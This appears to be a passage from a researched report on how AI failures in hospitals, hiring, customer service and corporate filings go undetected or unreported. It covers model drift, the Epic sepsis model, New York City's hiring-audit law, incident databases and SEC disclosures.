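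A doctor with 20 patients in the high-risk group would have seen three or four of them go into hospital or die in the first year, and about three in the last, a difference too small for anyone to notice on a ward. A single wrong prediction doesn't prove that a model has failed, because a model that gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease also gives them a 20% chance of being healthy. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain that the fault appears only across many patients, for example if 100 people all receive an estimate of 80% and only 30 have the disease. Drift can therefore delay treatment for many people without producing an event that any of their doctors would have to report.

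### Comparing predicted and observed cases

*Perioperative risk scores* describes a basic check for drift, in which a hospital compares the average risk its model predicts with the share of patients who actually fall ill. In the following invented example, a hospital admits 2,000 patients a month and uses a model to predict who will develop a serious infection.

| Month | Average predicted risk | Expected cases | Observed cases | Observed ÷ expected |
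|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5.0% | 100 | 97 | 0.97 |
| February | 5.1% | 102 | 106 | 1.04 |
| March | 5.0% | 100 | 118 | 1.18 |
| April | 4.9% | 98 | 127 | 1.30 |
| May | 5.0% | 100 | 134 | 1.34 |

When a hospital expects 100 cases, chance alone will usually produce between about 80 and 120. The March count could therefore be due to chance, but the April and May counts probably are not. Someone should find out whether the patients, the records or the treatments have changed.

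A hospital a tenth of this size would expect 10 cases a month and could easily see anything from 4 to 16 by chance, so it could not detect the same drift from one month's figures. Over a full year it would expect 120 cases and see about 160, which is too many to attribute to chance, but by then the model would have been underestimating risk for a year.

This check can miss serious faults. A model that gave every patient a 5% risk would pass it but be useless for deciding whom to watch, so a hospital also needs to test whether the patients who fall ill had higher scores than the rest.

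Treatment can also distort the comparison between predictions and outcomes. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that if doctors act on a high score and prevent the illness, the prediction looks wrong. UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care could have the opposite effect and make themselves come true. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, also warn that treatment prompted by a prediction complicates monitoring. It can even hide drift, for example when a model predicts 100 infections and 130 patients would have developed one without treatment. If early treatment prevents 30 of those infections, the hospital records 100 cases and the model still appears accurate.

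### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 on the company's fact sheet.

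Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Doctors often recognised sepsis without the model, and 60% of the patients it missed still received antibiotics in time, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for about every 38 stays with an alert.

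According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Epic also described the 183 patients as people doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold does affect the number of false alarms, but Michigan's was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the score of 0.63, which summarises the model's performance at every threshold. Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers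 imprecise.

The Michigan study found that the model was inaccurate from early in its use there. It did not measure change over time, although it is often cited as a warning about drift. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, did not measure change over time either. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47 on those made before doctors had also begun to test for sepsis or treat it. The model apparently relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

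Better evidence of a change over time comes from the start of the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model's accuracy may have fallen, but the study did not measure it. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of the alerts may have been correct.

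In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the AI model's alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The nurses noticed the problem because it interrupted their work. If the model had begun to miss more patients, the nurses would have received fewer alerts and had no obvious reason to complain.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits.

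The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The new version also scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.83, when the researchers judged every prediction separately instead of each visit once.

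The 2026 validation may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy. Patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, so a large overstatement is less likely. They collected the data soon after each switch, so they could not test whether the new version's accuracy will fall over time.

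By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. Some may have kept the original because they tested it and were satisfied, since its accuracy varies so much between hospitals. Others may lack the staff to switch, or may never have tested it.

### Payments for adopting prediction models

Epic also gave hospitals a financial reason to adopt prediction models. In July 2021 STAT reported that the company had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The payments came from an "honor roll" programme, launched in 2017, that also rewarded other technical upgrades.

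Epic said the programme was voluntary and the sepsis model was free. Hospitals in the programme had to use a model that predicted sepsis early, but it could come from another company or their own staff. This weakens the incentive to hide faults in Epic's model, because a hospital could replace it and still qualify. A hospital that wanted to stop predicting sepsis altogether would have had more to lose. These terms date from 2021 and may have changed since.

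The money went to hospitals and health systems, and there is no evidence that any manager's own pay depended on it. Employees of several major health systems still told STAT that the sepsis model often failed to identify patients in advance and raised frequent false alarms. Epic pointed to better results at some hospitals, including a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health after it began using the model.

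### Which hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used prediction models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The American Hospital Association's surveys suggest that testing is becoming more common. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

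A single test before a model goes into use cannot reveal drift. In the 2024 survey, 58% of hospitals said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and about 20% more did so for some of them. Yet *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true if hospitals count occasional or informal checks as monitoring.

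In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals tested all or most of their prediction models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. For bias, the figures were 31% and 62%. Rural hospitals also tested less than urban ones. Many independent and rural hospitals are small, so even if they did monitor their models, they would need longer to tell a real fall in accuracy from chance variation.

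### Reports to the US regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including some AI software. For the years 2010 to 2023, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The database does not record how often people use each device, and the manufacturers of these two products may report more diligently, so the counts are not enough to conclude that the products are the most dangerous.

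None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Some reports were also misleading because they described events that the AI did not cause. Both recorded deaths were of people who had used the glucose monitor, but their families did not attribute the deaths to it. In another case, a manufacturer reported an injury after its heart test wrongly cleared a patient, then traced the error to an analyst rather than the software. Other failures never reach the database.

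The form is poorly suited to reporting drift because it is designed for individual events. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but a gradual loss of accuracy has no specific date or identifiable victim. Doctors may also start ignoring an unhelpful tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in their training data and in the conditions where hospitals use their devices. These reports would identify some causes of drift before anyone had to prove that it had harmed a patient.

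### A voluntary scheme for hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on using AI (CHAI, 2025). According to National Law Review, it encourages hospitals to send confidential reports of near misses, unsafe recommendations and performance failures to existing patient safety organisations. Hospitals can also contribute to a CHAI registry that pools anonymous reports. "Performance failures" could include drift, so the scheme is better suited to reporting drift than the FDA's form is.

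The guidance also asks hospitals to decide who is responsible for monitoring AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Without that step, a registry would receive few reports of drift, because staff cannot report a decline that nobody has measured. The Joint Commission has since introduced a certification for responsible use of AI, according to 24x7. Like the guidance, it is voluntary, so the hospitals that apply will probably be those already checking their models.

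### Incentives, missing data and missing staff

The absence of reports about drift is weak evidence that staff are keeping quiet, because many hospitals don't have the figures that would reveal drift. Nong's team suggested that hospitals may skip thorough testing because of its cost, or because they lack the technical skills, underestimate the harm, believe nobody requires it, or get no financial reward for it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Only the last reason is about incentives, and it is the lack of a reward for testing rather than a penalty for reporting problems.

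Differences in which hospitals test their models also suggest that resources affect testing more than fear of embarrassment does. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used models from their records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more. The hospitals that built their own models have the data and technical staff to test them. If fear of embarrassment were the main obstacle, these hospitals should have been the most reluctant to test, since a bad result would reflect on them.

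It seems less common for a hospital to have nobody formally accountable for evaluating its models. In the 2024 survey, only 3% of hospitals said that none of the listed people or committees was accountable for this, and 74% named more than one. But 18% did not know whether they monitored their models after introducing them. Several committees may share responsibility without any of them evaluating the models.

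None of this rules out incentives, since the lack of data may be partly a choice by managers who would rather not look for faults. A health system could investigate by sending the monthly comparison of predicted and observed cases to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals. If staff there soon reported most of the drift it showed, their earlier silence was probably due to a lack of information. If the ratio stayed at 1.3 for months and nobody reported it, the health system could check whether silence was more common among managers whose appraisals depended on the model.

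## Fairness problems in product teams and in New York City hiring

A fairness problem, like drift in a hospital model, shows up only in rates across many cases. Finding one also requires comparing groups of people, and the result can become evidence against the firm in court. The research on this concerns AI directly, but most of it measures whether people test AI systems, feel safe raising concerns or publish test results. Very little measures what employees report to their managers.

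Suppose the home insurer's claims tool wrongly sends 4% of genuine claims to the fraud queue when customers write in their first language, and 8% when they write in a second language. If 42,000 of the year's 50,000 genuine claims are in a first language, the tool makes 1,680 errors on those claims and 640 on the other 8,000. A manager who only counted complaints might think that first-language customers were worse off.

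Anyone who compares the error rates creates a record that the tool makes twice as many errors for one group. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that under US employment law, a firm can be liable for a hiring process that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. A firm that avoids the test can therefore still be liable, but a rejected applicant may have no evidence. Testing protects a firm that fixes what it finds, but it is riskier for one that finds a gap and keeps using the tool.

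### What product managers are rewarded for

In software companies, product managers set much of a team's agenda and prepare its products for release. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers about the responsible use of generative AI. They also surveyed 303 people who work in product management, though only 49% called themselves product managers. Google funded the research.

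All the interviewees worked in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry. Technology firms often build AI as well as use it, so their staff probably have more skill and opportunity to test it than a claims manager at an insurer.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", that is, to releasing products. Jae also complained about reviews that stop a release without telling the team how to proceed. Under these conditions, a fairness test is unattractive because it takes time even if it finds nothing, and it may block the release if it finds a gap. Either result can delay a manager's promotion.

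In the survey, 37% of respondents said a lack of incentives made it harder for them or their team to use generative AI responsibly. More cited a lack of resources or tools (46%) or were unclear about what responsibility meant (77%). About 80% had still taken at least one of the steps in the table.

| Practice | Share who had done it | Significantly more common where employers had clear incentives? |
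|---|---|---|
| Protecting private data | 47% | No |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% | Yes |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% | Yes |
| Making data and models more transparent, for example by documenting them | 31% | No |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30% | Yes |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% | Yes |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% | Yes |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make a system misbehave) | 14% | Yes |

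Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can take easy steps, such as protecting private data, without a reward, but that audits and bias tests need incentives and wider support. They say the same of delaying a product's release, although the survey did not ask about it. The distinction is plausible, because a bias test usually needs specialists and time that a product manager does not control.

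The survey supports this division less firmly than the table suggests. Smith and colleagues measured each practice's link to incentives with an odds ratio, where 1 means no link. The ratio was 1.55 for the two practices without a significant link and ranged from 1.87 to 4.14 for the other six. A survey of 303 people cannot reliably distinguish 1.55 from 1.87, so incentives may matter somewhat for those two practices too.

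### What "fourteen times more likely" means

The paper's opening summary credits leadership commitment and company principles with making some practices up to fourteen times more likely. But that figure comes from an odds ratio of 14.44 linking adversarial testing to a formal company policy on generative AI. The highest odds ratios were 4.42 for leadership commitment and 7.06 for principles.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 14 doesn't mean that the event is 14 times as likely. If 5% of people at firms without a policy did adversarial testing, for example, the odds would be 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.44 gives a chance of about 43% at firms with a policy, which is less than nine times as high.

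Only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate depends on few people. It also doesn't show that having a policy leads to testing, and Smith and colleagues suggest that firms may introduce both as parts of one plan. For audits of AI tools, the odds ratio for having a policy was only 2.20.

In earlier studies, engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as the people who decide what to do about fairness problems. The product managers in these interviews thought that more senior managers decided, or that another team had already checked. One of them, Peter, trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. An engineer who takes a concern to a manager like Peter may believe she has escalated it, even though the manager doesn't expect to act on it.

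### The wider research on responsible AI

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mention that firms often give responsible-AI work, including fairness testing, lower priority than other AI development. In many of these studies, employees said that leaders resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

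Fairness testing seems to have become more routine. In early studies, many participants had never done any, and some developers had discovered biases by chance. In studies since 2023, more participants have described established testing procedures. Some firms have also given employees an incentive to be open, by setting performance targets that include good documentation of how a model performs. But the earlier and later studies mostly cover different people at different firms, which may explain part of the improvement.

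A lack of skill explains some of the remaining neglect. Several studies found that employees did not understand the measures in their fairness-testing software. In one study, many ran every available measure, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Better pay for testing would not teach these employees which measure to use, and it might encourage more of them to choose one that makes the model look fair.

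Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Most of the evidence is therefore what people say about their own work. An employee who never tested a model for bias may find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit a lack of interest. The reviewers were also assessing their own field, since all nine had previously published studies of this kind. Five of them work at Microsoft Research.

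Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing employees in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). (RAI stands for responsible AI.) A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the section on fairness. Responsible AI came up only once in the project meetings, in passing, and teams treated it as a low risk compared with client deadlines. Another team completed its assessment forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied.

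The same researchers then gave 29 practitioners stories about harm that AI systems might cause. Those who read vivid, surprising stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones. Nobody's pay or promotion prospects changed, which suggests that some of the neglect comes from employees' belief that fairness is irrelevant to their own models. But listing imaginary harms is much less risky for an employee than reporting a real one that could delay a release.

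### A vendor's survey on the fear of reporting

Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, commissioned a survey that asked employees more directly about reporting. According to HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation*, 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output at work. Three in ten said they felt unsafe raising such problems inside the company because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

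Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) says the survey covered the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia, although HRreview describes the sample as British. The survey included 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees. Workplace Intelligence, the research firm that ran it, dates the fieldwork from 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 in its *Case Study*. The employees had non-technical jobs and already used AI at work, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), so they resemble claims handlers more than the product managers do.

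Writer has a commercial interest in striking results. In the case study, a Writer vice-president praises the research firm for earning media attention and "driving lead velocity" (bringing in potential customers faster). Writer's summary page for the report also leaves out the three percentages and the wording of the questions behind them.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't measure underreporting. The 30% who felt unsafe are a share of all employees, not of the 28% who had seen bad output. If feeling unsafe and seeing bad output were unrelated, about 8% of employees would fall into both groups, but the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. Some people will also report a problem even though they feel unsafe, while others will feel safe and not bother.

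The gap between executives and employees may also be smaller than it looks. If 70% of employees feel safe, an executive who says employees are comfortable is right about most of them. But that executive may still overlook a large minority, about 300 people in a firm of 1,000.

The fear could be related to AI-linked incentives. According to Writer, 60% of executives plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI, and an employee who criticises a tool might worry about being seen as one of them. But employees who distrust their managers may be just as afraid to report fraud or harassment. Without a comparable figure for fear of reporting those problems, it is unclear how much of the fear is about AI.

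### New York City's audit law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and by race or ethnicity. Firms might otherwise avoid this comparison. The law took effect in July 2023. Employers must get a new audit every year, publish a summary on their website, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers rent their tools from software companies.

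Each employer decides whether its tool is covered. The law applies if the employer

- relies only on the tool's score, ranking or classification,
- gives that result more weight than any other factor, or
- lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.

Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues point out that the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge an employer's decision.

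For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates

selection rate = applicants who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 men and 75 women. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the women's impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so under it an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

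Missing data can make the ratio unreliable. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, they could all be women whom the tool rejected. The women's selection rate would then be 75 ÷ 400, or about 19%, and their impact ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.83. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made this kind of calculation in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) for the audits they could find. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Where the number of such applicants was known, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% on the assumption that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

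The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, so it can comply without learning how its use of the tool affects different groups.

### What a missing audit can mean

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, report that 18 employers (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) had published a notice. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

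These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a visible audit might

- use no automated hiring tool, or one that the law doesn't cover,
- use a covered tool without having had it audited,
- have an audit but choose not to publish it, or
- have published it where the students didn't find it.

Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Suppose five of 100 employers publish audits. Compliance with the duty to publish is 100% if only those five use covered tools, but 10% if 50 employers do. A search of the employers' websites would find five audits in either case. When the researchers contacted the employers in their study, 26 completed a survey. Of those, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

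There is some evidence that employers hold back unfavourable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study's published audits were below 0.8. In a related study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

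Gerchick and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result differs from the Cornell study's partly because Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with low ratios, while the Cornell study counted the ratios themselves. The Cornell study had only 13 distinct audit reports, and its nine low ratios could have come from anywhere between one and nine of them. Quite a few employers evidently publish unfavourable figures. But Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and the published audits cannot show what the unpublished ones contain.

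### When not publishing is cheaper

The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or up to $547,500 for one that lasts a year. Wright and colleagues argue that an employer's lawyers may still advise against publishing an audit with unfavorable results, because federal investigators or rejected applicants could use it in a discrimination case.

Whether this advice makes financial sense depends on enforcement. In 2023 an employer paid $365,000 to settle the first federal case over bias in hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants. If publishing an audit raised the chance of a similar settlement by two percentage points, it would cost an employer $7,300 on average. Staying silent would cost less, an average of $5,475, if the chance of paying the city's full fine for it were 1%. At a 5% chance, the average cost of silence would rise to about $27,400,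 and publishing would be cheaper.

The same reasoning can put an employer off testing at all, since audit results could leak or end up in court. Yet the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also describe legal risk as one of the best arguments for testing, and employees cite current and expected regulations to persuade their bosses to pay for it. Both effects are plausible, because an employer has more reason to test if a regulator is likely to check, and less if testing would mainly produce evidence for someone who sues.

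One remedy would be a safe harbour, a rule that protects employers from some liability for what they disclose. US pilots get similar protection when they report their own mistakes. But a safe harbour for hiring audits could make it harder for applicants to win compensation for discrimination, so lawmakers might limit it to employers that promptly fix the problems they disclose.

Legal risk also makes it harder to tell whether AI-linked pay discourages fairness testing. The firm is liable, so its lawyers may discourage a test even when the manager in charge has no bonus at stake. None of the New York studies recorded how employers paid the people who chose whether to test or publish. If an insurer found that managers with and without bonuses for AI savings ordered fairness tests equally rarely, legal caution or a lack of skill would be a better explanation than the bonus.

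### The state's audit of the city

Enforcement of the hiring law appears to have been weak. It depended on complaints, and applicants seldom know whether a covered tool was used to assess them. When the Cornell study came out in 2024, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found mistakes in its reviews of employers. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the department agreed to most of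 the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement.

*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. The guide is a weak, secondary source for these numbers, and the possible violations are unproven. If the numbers are right, the department's low count reflected weak reviews more than employers' compliance. In those two years, an employer deciding whether to publish a bad audit had little reason to fear a fine.

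## What reaches incident databases, investors and regulators

Even when staff report an AI failure to a firm's leaders, outsiders may never hear of it. They mostly learn of AI failures from public databases, listed companies' filings for investors, and reports that firms are legally required to send to regulators. Most of the research on these records concerns AI directly, but it measures what becomes public rather than what employees tell their managers.

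### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors decide which submissions describe a distinct incident. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom seem to submit articles they happen to come across.

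The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It takes groups of news articles from a media-monitoring service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues described it. Articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart, and some entries are about general trends.

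People also compile the AIAAIC Repository, whose full name refers to "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines all three sources. Its dataset, which excludes duplicates and stories without actual harm, contains 2,872 incidents from the two databases that people compile and another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

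Because the databases depend on the news, their totals can change very differently from the harm itself. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. From 2024 to 2025, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. All conversations in which users sought this support rose from an estimated 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. The researchers' model gave a probability of only 59% that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

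### Six filters between a failure and a database

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a failure has to pass six filters to enter a public database. The table applies these filters to 1,000 failures of tools like the home insurer's, using invented figures for the share that passes each one.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can see the harm | 50% | 500 |
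| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 80% | 400 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 50% | 200 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 20 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 10 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 8 |

An AI-linked incentive could affect any of the first four filters. A claims manager might not check the tool, blame a handler for its mistake, leave the mistake out of the log, or keep the log inside the firm. If bonuses halved the share of failures that passed any one of these filters, the database would receive four failures instead of eight. It would also receive four if journalists lost interest in AI and the share of disclosed failures it captured fell by half. If bonuses halved disclosure while growing press interest doubled capture, the total would stay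 at eight and nobody outside would notice a change.

Some kinds of AI failure are much more likely to reach incident databases than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and can attract attention, such as a fatal self-driving car crash, but to miss slow or scattered harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Drift and fairness problems usually cause slow or scattered harm, so finding few of them in a database is weak evidence that they are rare.

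### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia began using an AI voice bot to find out what callers wanted and direct them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. It reversed this decision in August after a three-week review, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

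Staff quickly noticed a problem. They told their union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union was in a dispute with the bank, so it had a reason to portray the bank unfavourably. But the union also says management admitted it had not properly considered that calls would keep increasing for several months.

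Attributing the problem to AI is harder, because the bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. Suppose weekly calls rose from 50,000 to 55,000 and the bot handled 2,000. Staff would have had 53,000 to answer, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than before. The public accounts contain no evidence that the bot misdirected callers or gave wrong answers. They show that the bank misjudged how much work the bot would save. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it did not blame the bot.

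The bank presumably had call records, since it could say how far call volumes had fallen. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because, it says, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about those volumes. Union members had an unusually strong reason to make the problem public, because their jobs depended on the bank's claim about call volumes. The union could also speak for them without naming anyone. If the bank had kept the 45 employees and paid for overtime, people outside the bank would probably never have heard that it had not made the savings it expected.

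Once the dispute was in the news, a database could easily have recorded it, but it might not have met every database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm or near harm, and a busier call centre may not count as either. The OECD's monitor counts some job losses. OECD's *DBS Bank's AI Shift Prompts Major Workforce Restructuring* (2025) describes a Singapore bank's plan to replace 4,000 contract workers, with an AI-written explanation that classes the plan as harm to workers' livelihoods. A similar entry on the Australian case would describe the threatened jobs but might not mention the mistaken estimate.

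None of these accounts describes how the Commonwealth Bank paid the managers who estimated the savings. The managers may have made an honest mistake by relying on a few weeks of data, so the case is not evidence that pay led anyone to exaggerate or stay silent.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these descriptions covered the kinds of AI incident that later occurred. They started with 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Each company had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one of the incidents.

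The researchers used a language model to assign each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. They then compared 1,901 incidents with the company's filings before the incident and its next regular filing. They also counted any special filing in which the company reported the incident. Most of the remaining incidents could not be compared because they involved no company registered with the SEC.

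| When the filings disclosed the incident's type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack. They did so for 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include damage to the supply of reliable information, to democracy and to the distribution of power. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms reduced visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, had not mentioned that kind of risk. The researchers suggest that companies mainly disclose harms that could cost them money, for instance through lawsuits, but they did not measure those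 costs.

The 67% figure is generous because a very general sentence can count as disclosure. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for a case in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The gap depends partly on how broad the categories are. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 50% to 42%. For social system harms it fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to public information. Even when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, 26% of all incidents had none.

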